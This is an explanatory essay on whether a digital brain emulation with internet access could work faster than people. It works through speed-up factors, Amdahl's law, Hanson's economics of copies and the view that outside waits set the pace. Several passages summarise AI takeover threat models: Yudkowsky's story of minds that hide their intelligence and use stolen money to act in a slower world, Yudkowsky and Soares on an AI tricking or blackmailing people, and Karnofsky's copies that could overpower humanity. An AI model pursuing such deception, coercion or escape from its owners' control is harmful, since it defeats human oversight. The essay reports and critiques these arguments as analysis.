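# Could a digital emulation of a human, connected to the internet, work much faster than a person?

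## What a digital emulation is and what "working faster" means

A digital emulation of a human, or "upload", would be a software copy of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but writers on the future have discussed the idea for decades, largely because software, unlike a brain, can be copied and runs faster on a faster computer. With an internet connection, an emulation could read, write programs, send email, trade and hire people.

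A digital emulation of a human could do some work much faster than a person, but much other work would speed up by a good deal less than its thinking did. If it ran on a fast enough computer, its speedup on a proof or a novel would roughly match its speedup in thinking. A job that depends on other people's replies, deliveries or experiments would speed up only in the parts the emulation did itself, and would still take at least as long as the waiting. People who expect enormous gains and people who expect modest ones disagree mostly about how much of the work is waiting, and how far a clever and well-connected emulation could reduce it. Computers may not be fast enough at first, so early emulations might run slower than a brain.

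### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the task into three steps.

1. **Scan the brain.** Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each one. Experts whom the institute consulted broadly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. The original brain would probably not survive, because the authors saw poor prospects for scanning a living one in such detail.
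2. **Model how its cells behave.** Software would trace every cell through the stack of images, find the synapses (the junctions where cells signal to each other) and estimate how each part responds to its inputs.
3. **Run the model.** A computer would update the state of every part from moment to moment. It would also simulate enough of a body and its surroundings for the emulation to sense and act.

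More recent work puts more weight on recording live brain activity. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a core capability alongside mapping and modelling, because nobody yet knows how to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure alone.

"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain as a system whose state x(t) changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the inputs, and whose outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and starting state, its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its internal rule is also the same as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so a model can't be expected to match one exactly over long periods. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a model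 whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

This definition does not specify how fast the emulation runs. The variable t counts the model's steps, and a computer may take a millisecond or a year to compute each one. If the inputs come from a virtual room, the computer can speed them up along with the brain, but if they come from a human colleague, they arrive when the colleague sends them.

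Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail, the brain's workings affect what it does only through a few summary quantities. Computers have this property, which is why one machine can emulate another without modelling individual electrons. If brains lack it, emulation may be impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom also define several levels of success, and the one that matters for work is an emulation able to perform all the tasks of some normally human job. They treat consciousness as a separate criterion, so we can ask how fast an emulation could work without settling whether it would feel anything.

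As of late 2026, human-scale efforts are still at the feasibility-testing stage. Stanford University announced in November that it would build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, which the team hopes to collect from roughly 100 people over five years. The twin would probably not be an emulation in the strict sense. The project relies on magnetic resonance imaging and magnetoencephalography, which record from outside the skull, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge that such non-invasive methods cannot supply the cell-level detail an emulation needs.

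Even a successful project might not copy anyone in particular. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps in the data from each. Emulating a specific person, with that person's memories and job skills, is a further step that is assumed in most of the economic argument.

### A short history of the idea

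The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that synthetic parts might gradually replace the cells of a brain. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's central computer stores its inhabitants' minds between lives. Sandberg and Bostrom, who trace this history, credit the computer scientist Ralph Merkle with the first careful technical analysis. Merkle predicted in 1989 that a complete map of the brain's cellular connections was only a few decades away. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in *Mind Children*.

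Hanson took up the economic question a little later, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that human-level AI might be extremely hard to design. Computers could then become as powerful as a brain before anyone knew how to program intelligence into them, and copying a brain would be quicker. He compared this to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as he understands the language it is written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses.

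Hanson expected uploads to run at many times human speed, but he thought copying would change the world more. A trained upload could agree to be copied, and the copy could start work at once, so pay in its trade would fall towards the lowest wage any such upload would accept.

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day meeting of neuroscientists, computing experts and brain-scanning specialists that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in May 2007. The participants deliberately left out social and economic consequences. As a result, the literature on whether an emulation could exist has developed rather separately from the literature on what it could get done, and a claim about speed does not always mean the same thing in both.

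### Three things that "faster" can mean

**Thinking speed** is the number of hours of thought an emulation gets through in one hour of clock time. This number is called its speed-up factor, k, and is 1 for a person. The emulation's subjective time, meaning the time it experiences, is clock time multiplied by k. Hanson worked through an example with a k of about 260, in which emulations might live under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that even a mind 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thought every year.

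**Total output** is how much work all workers together get done in a given period. Copying an emulation can raise it even if no copy thinks faster than the original. A human child, Sotala notes, needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, while a copy of a digital mind needs only hardware to run on.

**Completion time** is the clock time from the start of a job until its result is accepted, including any waiting. A customer who wants a job done "fast" usually means a short completion time.

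These can differ by large factors. Hanson gives contract law as an example of a trade for uploads. If a contract needs 30 hours of reading and drafting, then 10 hours of waiting for the client and the other side to respond (invented figures), a person working straight through would finish in 40 hours.

| Who does the work | Thinking speed | Clock time for one contract | Contracts finished in the first 40 hours |
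|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 40 hours | 1 |
| 100 copies at human speed, one contract each | 1 | 40 hours | 100 |
| One emulation that idles while it waits | 100 | 10.3 hours | 3 |
| One emulation that starts new contracts while it waits | 100 | 10.3 hours | 100 |

The hundred copies multiply output by a hundred, but no client gets a contract any sooner. They could shorten a single job only if its 30 hours of drafting divided into parts that different copies could do at the same time. When each clause depends on the one before, extra copies don't help. The single fast emulation cuts completion time to about a quarter, not a hundredth, but it can match the output of the hundred copies if it has other clients' contracts to work on while it waits. This requires a hundred clients who don't all send their drafts to the same few people for approval, since that would lengthen the waits.

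### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind the table is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can use them. The same reasoning holds for any job in which some steps get faster and others do not.

Let the whole job take one unit of time at human speed, and let p be the share of it that speeds up. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The share p now takes p/k. The new total is (1 − p) + p/k, and the speed-up of the whole job, S, is the old time divided by the new:

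S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). In the contract example p is 30/40, or 0.75, so the job can't be done more than 4 times as fast, however large k is. An emulation with a k of 100 does it 3.9 times as fast, and a computer ten times faster still would save the client only about another quarter of an hour. At a k of 100, the emulation would experience the ten hours of waiting for a reply as about six weeks.

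Amdahl's law is undisputed algebra, but people can dispute the value of p and whether it stays constant. The law assumes that the job's steps and waits are fixed, and a fast worker may have good reason to rearrange them. It could prepare for every likely reply before the reply comes, or replace a slow step with one that needs more thought and less waiting. Sotala also cites a 1988 rejoinder from computing by John Gustafson: people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems, and the part that grows is mostly the part that speeds up. For our lawyer, this would mean a far more thorough contract in the same ten hours. That is a real gain in quality or quantity, but the contract would still not be ready for someone who needed it by lunchtime.

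### What an internet connection adds

An emulation with no connection to anything would be in a bad way. Hanson thought that it would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He also thought that very little contact would be enough to change this, and that uploads with crude fingers and crude eyes or ears could earn a living at work such as writing novels or doing mathematics. These are jobs whose raw material is mostly in the worker's head, so p is close to 1 and nearly all of the thinking speed survives into the finished work. An emulation sealed off with a good library could do them too, although nobody outside would benefit until someone opened the door. (Sceptics have a thought experiment about a fast mind in a sealed chamber, which belongs with their case.)

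With a browser, an email account and some money, the same emulation can do many more kinds of work, including many jobs it could not do at all without the connection. It can look up what it does not know, including that day's news. It can use other people's software and rent more computers. It can also find customers, which the sealed mathematician lacks, and pay people to do physical work.

Speeding up an emulation does not speed up the people and processes around it. A supplier who answers email once a day still does so, and concrete takes just as long to set. At Hanson's factor of 260, a web page that takes one second to load takes more than four subjective minutes. Hanson wrote that computers would seem slower to a fast upload, and that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger. He added that an upload could read the books on a new trade quickly, but people learn most of a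 job by watching and working with colleagues, and at first those colleagues would be ordinary humans. Most of the processes around the upload would also run at human pace, so he doubted that very high speed would at first be worth the cost of the hardware.

An internet connection makes an emulation far more useful, partly by giving it jobs with a lower p. A connected emulation may therefore have a smaller speed-up on its typical job than one without a connection doing mathematics, even though it produces much more that people want to buy.

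Hanson did not think the drag would last forever. As uploads became a larger part of the economy, whole communities of them could settle on a common high speed, and a fast worker waits much less when its colleagues, suppliers and customers are also fast. An argument that is sound for one emulation in a human world may therefore fail for a million emulations dealing mainly with each other.

### AI agents as a stand-in

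Hanson's scenario had uploads arriving before human-level AI. Instead, AI has advanced so far ahead of emulation that the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* asks whether emulations could help at all during the transition to superintelligence. This order helps with the question of working speed because people can already time AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using software, websites or other tools.

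An AI agent resembles a connected emulation in the ways that affect how long it has to wait. Both are software, operators can run many copies of either, and both reach the world through the same browsers, inboxes and payment forms. A website that requires proof of identity would delay either one, as would a manager who reviews work only on Fridays. Measurements of how long agents spend on these delays should therefore apply fairly well to emulations.

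Measurements of an agent's ability carry over less well to an emulation, because an agent is not a copy of anyone. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds. An emulated accountant would have the original's training, habits and sense of when a figure looks wrong, so an agent's failure at a job that a competent accountant can do is only weak evidence that the emulation would fail too.

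The comparison can also overstate how fast emulations would be. The designers of an AI system may use any method that works, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the way the brain works, so Sotala suggests that the AI might need much less computing power. An AI agent that writes a page in seconds therefore does not show that an emulated author could. Emulations would also get tired and bored. Sotala cites one remedy from the researcher Carl Shulman, which is to save a copy of the emulation while it is rested, then delete the tired version and restart from the saved one. That might work for routine tasks, but on a long project the fresh copy would first have to read its predecessor's notes.

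An emulation might have a legal advantage over an AI. Sotala raises the possibility that the law would treat an upload as the same person, with that person's property and presumably the right to sign documents, while an AI would have to act through an owner or a front company. An emulated person might therefore be able to open a bank account in cases where an AI agent would get stuck because no bank would give it one.

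## The case that a connected emulation would far outpace people

Some writers expect a connected emulation to far outpace people because it would think thousands or millions of times faster, and most of that advantage would carry over to how quickly it finishes work. Others argue that an emulation need not think any faster than its original, because millions of copies could work at once. The economist Robin Hanson connects the two arguments by estimating what extra speed and extra copies would each cost.

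### Speed superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), is a brain emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Milan quotes this passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*.

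These figures are clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor, k. At a k of 10,000, a book that takes a person ten hours takes 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon holds 40,000 subjective hours, or about four and a half years. At a k of a million, eight hours gives a little over 900 subjective years. In terms of Amdahl's law, Bostrom assumes that p, the share of the job that speeds up, is 1. That is reasonable for reading a book already in memory, and nearly so for a thesis in philosophy or pure mathematics, but not for a thesis in cell biology, because the cells would not speed up.

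The same passage describes how the outside world would look at 10,000 times human speed. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it fall towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Bostrom's estimate of several hours is a little high. A cup dropped from a metre up lands in 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. That might be just enough time for the papers and the nap, but if the shop's website took a full second to load, the cup would land before the first page appeared.

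Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, points out that every invention and scientific theory has had to come from a human brain. Brain power is therefore arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops, and faster brains would ease that limit.

The history of science gives this claim uneven support. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, one reader used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. If brain power were the main limit, the growth in the number of scientists should have produced far more advances. A reader who had worked on graphene replied that the easy discoveries are made first. He said the earliest graphene experiments were simple enough for many people to do, and each of his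 own was much harder than the last. Harder problems need more thought, which fits Bostrom's argument, but much of the added difficulty in this case was in the lab work, where thinking faster helps less.

An emulation would also wear out, which a designed AI might not. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy of emulations, Hanson (2016) argues that minds lose flexibility as they adapt to what they have already learned, so that within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. At a million times human speed, three centuries pass in less than three hours. Bostrom's thousand-year working day would therefore need about three emulations working in turn, each starting from its predecessor's notes.

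### Why a fast mind would prefer digital objects

Bostrom says that a speed superintelligence would prefer to work with digital objects, such as programs, proofs, designs and virtual rooms. A programmer can change a line of code as soon as he thinks of the change, without waiting for a physical process like glue drying, which takes the same time however fast he thinks. *Superintelligence 5* lists being very small as the other way to cope with a slow world. Short limbs can move back and forth faster than long ones, and Hanson calculates that an emulation at 1,000 times human speed would find it natural to control a body about a millimetre tall.

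The preference for digital objects also partly answers Amdahl's law, because an emulation could choose jobs whose materials are all on a computer and leave physical work to people. The optimistic case then depends on a large supply of well-paid digital work and doesn't require the average job to speed up much. Demand still sets a limit. Few people would want to read the 900 years' worth of novels that an emulation running a million times faster than a person could write in about eight hours, but someone might pay for 900 years of work on one important theorem.

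Digital objects are still slow to reach if they are far away. Hanson estimates that emulations at 1,000 times human speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they were within 15 kilometres of each other. A person reacts in roughly a tenth of a second, so these emulations would react in a tenth of a millisecond, the time light takes to travel 15 kilometres and back. At a million times human speed, the distance shrinks to 15 metres. A very fast emulation would probably download whatever it could, work from local copies, and use the internet mainly for things that change, such as messages, prices and news.

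### Thinking in place of data

In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that a fast thinker could work out a great deal from very few facts, without having to wait for more. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140.

One night the stars begin to flicker, one star each second, in a pattern of bright and dim visible only from Earth. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. After years of study, scientists have two leading theories, one of which is that the pattern is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years after the first and supports that theory, and a third arrives ten years after that. By then physicists have a good but incomplete theory of how things move in the other universe. The pictures are frames of a video, sent by beings who live vastly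 more slowly than people.

Thousands of years later, people realize that the beings are trying to teach them the word "rock", and conclude that the beings are not very bright. Humanity hides its intelligence and persuades the beings to give it internet access. It reads their science, sends designs to laboratories that make their equivalent of proteins, and uses stolen money to pay someone to mix vials delivered by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build better ones, which let people act in the other universe at a reasonable speed. All this takes half a billion years for humanity and three days for the beings.

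Yudkowsky wants readers to recognize themselves in the slow beings. His stated moral is that even Einstein extracted only a tiny part of what he could have learned from his observations. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit, because one more bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. This means n bits can single out one hypothesis from at most 2ⁿ equally likely ones. Ten bits are enough to single out one of 1,024 such hypotheses, and each picture in the story has more than four million bits, although many of them are redundant. Extra thought can therefore replace many extra observations when the data already contain the answer.

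Yudkowsky also accepts that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. An emulated lawyer could study a client's old emails for a subjective decade and still not know whether the client will accept a new clause, especially if the client has not decided. Many delays in ordinary work are waits for facts like this, which nobody has recorded or do not exist yet. The story is more convincing about physics, where a few laws govern a great deal, than about business or medicine.

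Half a billion years in three days implies a k of about 60 billion, which is 60,000 times Bostrom's higher figure. The fast side is also a whole civilization in which one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. A single emulated accountant would have neither the numbers nor the talent. Even so, the civilization needs three days, and most of its people spend that time asleep in cold storage because the other side answers so slowly. Yudkowsky claims that a fast mind would need the outside world only briefly, until it had tools that worked at its own speed. He doesn't deny that it would have to wait for the outside world until then.

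### People in slow motion

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point with a slow-motion video of people at a railway station, most of whom appear motionless. He asks the viewer to imagine AI systems all over the world that decide and act ten million times faster than people. To such systems, people would be like plants or rocks. The online essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* makes the same comparison for an upload running at a million times human speed. The upload would live a subjective year every thirty seconds, and watching a person walk to work would be like watching grass grow.

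Critch had noticed that when he described one way AI could go wrong, his listeners thought of a defence against it and stopped worrying. He wanted the video to convey an advantage that does not depend on any particular plan. A fast opponent could try many plans, and give each the equivalent of years of thought, before anyone had responded to the first. Critch had made the argument to about 30 people and shown the video to about half of them. Those who saw it seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own thoughts. This is informal evidence that the comparison gets people thinking, but it doesn't show whether the comparison is accurate.

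The factor of ten million seems to come from dividing a computer chip's clock rate by a nerve cell's firing rate, but a chip would need many clock ticks to simulate one firing. The video slows the scene by a much smaller factor, perhaps only 26, according to a viewer who compared the frame rates. This somewhat strengthens Critch's case, since people look nearly motionless even at 26. A larger problem is that he assumes action would speed up along with thought, when the people carrying out a fast mind's orders would still take their usual time.

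### Anything a remote worker can do

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that an AI with direct internet access could do anything a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer. They argue that an AI that can talk to people is not really confined to its owner's computers, because it could pay, trick, blackmail or simply ask someone to help, much as crime bosses have run their businesses from prison. As early examples, they cite language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

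The claim is easier to defend for an emulation than for an AI. If the original person could do a job remotely, a successful emulation could do it too, as long as employers and websites would deal with it. But this doesn't establish how fast the emulation could work, since it would face the same waits in each job. The Halloween parade is also better evidence that a model can reach many people than that it can control what they do, because the model had not been trying to gather a crowd.

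Speed would help an emulation deal with people, even though the people would not speed up. At a k of 1,000, a half-second pause in a phone call gives an emulation more than eight minutes to plan its next sentence. It could check its notes, write three drafts and still seem to answer at once. For talking to a thousand people at the same time, a thousand copies with one caller each would do much better than a single emulation. Some optimists suggest that one fast mind could talk to thousands of people at once, and at this speed it would have a subjective second for each of 1,000 callers in every second of clock time. But an emulation has a human memory, and no human could follow a thousand conversations while switching between them every second.

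### Several hundred million workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out to show that AI could overpower humanity even if it were no cleverer than people. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimates how many digital workers the maker of the first human-level AI could run. The estimate bears on ordinary work too, and rests on these assumptions:

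- The AI can do more or less any intellectual task that a person can do from a computer.
- Training the AI takes far more computing than running it.
- Whoever trained the AI can use the same computing power afterwards to run copies.

Karnofsky adapts his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing a human-level AI might need. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the amount of computing used in training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

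That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, and Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. His inputs are rough, and the running cost he uses is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, although he says her central assumptions as a whole would give an even larger population.

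Karnofsky was writing about AI, and only some of his assumptions hold for emulations. Like the AI he describes, an emulation could do remote work, for the reason already given. It could also be copied, and each copy would start with all of the original's training.

The assumption about training applies less well to emulations. The makers of an emulation would scan a brain and build a model from the scan, and much of their budget might go on microscopes and laboratory work, which could not be used to run the emulation. They could end up with the world's first emulation and only just enough computers to run it. They would have computers to spare if building the model meant running it repeatedly and comparing it with recordings of real brains, but nobody yet knows how much computing that would take.

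The amount of computing each copy needs matters just as much, because doubling it halves the number of copies that can run. If an emulation needed 10,000 times as much computing as Karnofsky's AI (an illustrative figure), the same computers could run about 30,000 copies, which is the workforce of a large company and far fewer than 5 per cent of the world's workers.

The copies could pay for their own expansion only while each earned more than its computer cost. Hanson expects competition between emulations to push almost all wages down to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Such wages would still allow some growth, but much less than the first emulation's salary would. Karnofsky also imagines a workforce with the skills of scientists, software engineers and financial traders, whereas the copies of one accountant would all be accountants. Hanson's remedy is to train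 one copy in a new trade and then copy the result. The training would take as much subjective time as it takes a person, but would be needed only once.

For emulations, the argument from numbers therefore depends mainly on the price of suitable computers when the first emulation arrives. If they are cheap, the population could grow very large without any copy thinking faster than a person. The owner could also use the same computers to run fewer copies at higher speed. If cost rises in proportion to speed, running 300 million copies at human speed costs about as much as running 300,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed.

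### One fast mind or many slow ones

Hanson expects running costs to be roughly proportional to speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. *The Age of Em*, in a section available separately as *Scales*, attributes this to the brain working in parallel, with billions of nerve cells operating at the same time. An electronic processor is so much faster than a nerve cell that it can simulate many cells in turn. With twice as many processors, each has half as many cells to simulate and finishes in half the time.

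Hanson uses the term "top cheap speed" for the speed beyond which each further gain costs more than the last. He thinks a top cheap speed of a million times human speed is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough. Sceptics reply that processors use more energy per operation when they run faster, and would soon spend most of their time waiting for each other's signals.

The cost of memory behaves differently. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an emulation at twice the speed needs about twice the computing power, but no more memory, because the contents of its mind are the same size. If c is the computing cost of one subjective hour and m is the cost of storing one mind for an hour, then n emulations at speed k cost

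n(ck + m)

per hour of clock time. A thousand copies at human speed cost 1,000c + 1,000m, and one copy at 1,000 times human speed costs 1,000c + m.

The single fast copy is only very slightly cheaper. Hanson used the same reasoning to find the slowest speed worth running, k = m/c, at which computing and memory cost the same. Grace reports his estimate of that speed as between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. So m is at most about a millionth of c, and a buyer can ignore m when deciding whether to run a single fast copy.

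If Hanson is right about this, speed is almost free for a job that is all thinking. A job that needs 10,000 subjective hours costs about 10,000c at any speed up to the top cheap speed. The customer could have the job done a thousand times sooner for the same money by renting a thousand times as much hardware for a thousandth of the time. The choice between speed and copies then depends on the work. The table compares them on some invented jobs, ignoring time for rest.

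| Job | 1,000 copies at human speed | One copy at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate reports of 10 hours each | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| A 10,000-hour proof in which each step needs the one before | 10,000 hours (about 14 months) | 10 hours |
| A 10,000-hour program, of which 9,000 hours can be divided up | 1,009 hours (6 weeks) | 10 hours |
| 1,000 one-hour phone calls with human clients | 1 hour | 1,000 hours (6 weeks), one call at a time |

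The reports divide perfectly, so the fast copy and the thousand copies would finish the whole set at the same time. But the fast copy would deliver its first report after 36 seconds, while every customer of the thousand copies would wait the full ten hours. On the proof, 999 of the thousand copies would have nothing to do. Only a tenth of the work on the program has to be done in order, but that is enough to limit the thousand copies to working about ten times as fast as one person.

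*Superintelligence 5* concludes from similar reasoning that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. The guide mentions one exception, that a group can bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. The phone calls are another exception, because each lasts as long as the client wants to talk. The fast copy therefore needs six weeks to make the calls that the thousand copies finish within an hour.

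The need for rest also favours many copies over one fast copy. Hanson imagines emulations working perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day. The thousand copies could write their reports in one shift, without sleeping. At that rate, the fast copy would need 833 subjective days, or 20 hours of clock time, and would finish ten hours after the others. Its owner could reduce the delay by running it on faster hardware while it sleeps. The fast copy would also experience more than two years in which its human friends could send it only a few messages, so it would probably need the company of other emulations running at the same speed.

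Hanson expects buyers to pay for speed when work must be done in sequence or when finishing first matters. A company racing a rival to a patent gains little from a thousand copies of an emulation if the research has to go step by step. In a negotiation, the side that thinks faster can examine more replies before each move. Hanson also suggests that one very fast programmer, or a small team, might spend a subjective lifetime writing a single large piece of software, which would avoid the need to coordinate many programmers.

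Hanson's other main use for fast minds is management. Suppose a company has 256 workers in teams of four, with a boss for each team and a boss for every four bosses, up to the top. That makes 64 team bosses and 21 managers above them. Hanson would replace the 21 with a single manager who runs at about 21 times the workers' speed and deals with every team directly. The company would need the same total management time, but no information would get lost passing through three layers of managers.

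Critics asked why the workers in this company should be slow at all. Sixteen workers, four team bosses and a chief, all running at about 16 times the original speed, could do roughly the same work in the same time with far fewer people to coordinate. One answer is that fast minds have to be close together to talk comfortably, and space in the middle of a computing centre costs more. Another is that most customers need a job by a certain date and will pay only a little more to have it much sooner. Hanson expects most working emulations to run at about 1,000 times human speed, well below his top cheap speed, and those that often talk to people to stay close to human speed.

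## The case that the outside world sets the pace

Even if an emulation thought a thousand times faster than a person, most of its work might take nearly as long as before, because most jobs depend on people, machines or natural processes that keep their usual pace. One of the most detailed versions of this argument comes from a writer who then explained why he thought it failed for emulations.

### A year in a sealed chamber

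The essayist Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, uses the example of a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* where a year passes for every day outside. People inside therefore live 365 times faster than everyone else. The door opens only once per outside day, so they can't leave before their year is up. They also can't communicate with anyone outside, and they have only what they carried in.

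The cartoon's heroes use the chamber to train for fights that will decide the fate of the world, but Gwern thinks few other people would want it. The occupants don't gain any time, because they age a year for each day that passes outside. A student could return after a couple of weeks with a dozen doctorates, but would have spent the best years of life in something like a prison cell. Researchers would do badly too, because a broken laptop or one unanswered email could hold up a project until the door opened, and nobody outside could tell them that they were on the wrong track.

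Gwern finds that the more concrete a field is, the less it gains from the chamber. A hairdresser inside can't cut the hair of someone outside, and a doctor inside can't run a trial on patients outside. Even a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies and consists mostly of reading, often needs figures missing from the published papers, and someone has to ask the researchers for them. Pure mathematicians could work well in the chamber, but Gwern doubts that anyone would pay much to have a theorem a year sooner.

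The paying customers would be those racing against competitors. A hedge fund could send in its analysts with all their data, and a software company could clear a year's backlog in a day. Gwern thinks such a head start would easily be worth a few million dollars. Amdahl's law would still limit the benefit. If Google's programmers left the chamber with a year's worth of improvements to its Android phone software, their colleagues would still have to review, test and release them at the usual speed. Gwern concludes that a world with these chambers would look much like ours, with occasional bursts of progress. He compares the chamber to modafinil, a drug that lets people skip a night's sleep and is popular in some circles but has not revolutionized the world.

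The chamber would be more useful than an emulation in one respect, because everything inside it speeds up. Gwern suggests using it to mature cheese, or to find out in 10,000 days whether a clock can run for 10,000 years. A biologist could take monkeys inside and watch them grow old. A fast computer speeds up only the emulation running on it, so any monkeys the emulation studied would age at the normal rate.

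### Waiting at 1,000 times human speed

An emulation with an internet connection would still have to wait for nearly everything it needed from the outside world. The table lists some of these waits in subjective time, meaning time as the emulation would experience it.

| Wait | Clock time | At 10 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal crosses the Atlantic and comes back | 0.05 seconds | half a second | 50 seconds |
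| A web page loads | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Someone answers an email | 1 hour | 10 hours | about 6 weeks |
| An office closes for the night | 16 hours | nearly a week | nearly 2 years |
| A courier delivers a parcel | 2 days | 20 days | about 5½ years |

At a million times human speed, the one-hour wait for an email would last 114 years.

Engineers have much more room to speed up an emulation's thinking than its communication. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), estimates that the parts of a present-day computer switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter would allow. But light in an optical fibre already travels at about 70 per cent of its speed in empty space, so a perfect cable would only cut the 50-second delay to 35 seconds.

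Machines that move things are worse. Sandberg's estimate of the delay between sending a command and getting a response comes to

(2/v + K)L

where L is the size of the machine, v is the speed of the signal and K measures how sluggish the machine is. A signal travels along a one-metre robot arm and back in about ten billionths of a second. The arm itself might need half a second to swing round, which is more than eight minutes to an emulation at 1,000 times human speed. Smaller machines respond faster, but they can't lift a pallet.

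A fast observer would also get dim, noisy images, because a camera that takes a thousand times as many pictures per second collects a thousandth of the light in each one.

Sandberg also points out that a sensible decision has to wait for the information it depends on, so acting sooner means acting on less information. In October 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped. Sandberg uses this as an example of how hard it is to check a report when profits depend on reacting first.

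Even software can take calendar time to debug, because finding a bug depends on how long the program usually runs before it fails. A faster computer will shorten that time if the program runs by itself. But if the fault appears only when customers do something odd, perhaps once in a month of normal use, a faster programmer will not see it any earlier. More customers would help, since thirty people using the program at once would probably find the fault in about a day.

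The emulation's client would not experience the long subjective waits in the table. A one-hour wait for an email delays a report by one hour whether the emulation thinks at human speed or a thousand times faster. At the faster speed, the emulation could do about six weeks of thinking in that hour, which its owner would waste by leaving it idle.

### Problems that need more than thought

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he responds to a scenario in which a new AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours and has its first tiny machine two days later. People do much the same at the end of Yudkowsky's story about the slow aliens. Kelly expects little to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears.

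He argues that no one could discover how cells age by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting them requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulated cell could run very quickly, but researchers would still have to check it against real cells.

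Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, perhaps significantly. He says that thinking may be only a small part of science, but his argument depends on how small, and he gives no figure. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast thinker would finish a project twice as fast if thinking took half the time, but only about 5 per cent faster if it took a twentieth. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has since done much of one step in the scenario Kelly rejects. It predicts protein shapes well enough to have won its creators a Nobel Prize. It learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, which supports Kelly's view that thinking needs data, but it also shows how much thinking can achieve once the data exist.

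In a shorter piece on The Technium, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that solving problems also takes imagination, perseverance and experience. This is a stronger objection to a machine with only a high IQ than to an emulation, which would have as much imagination and experience as the person it copied.

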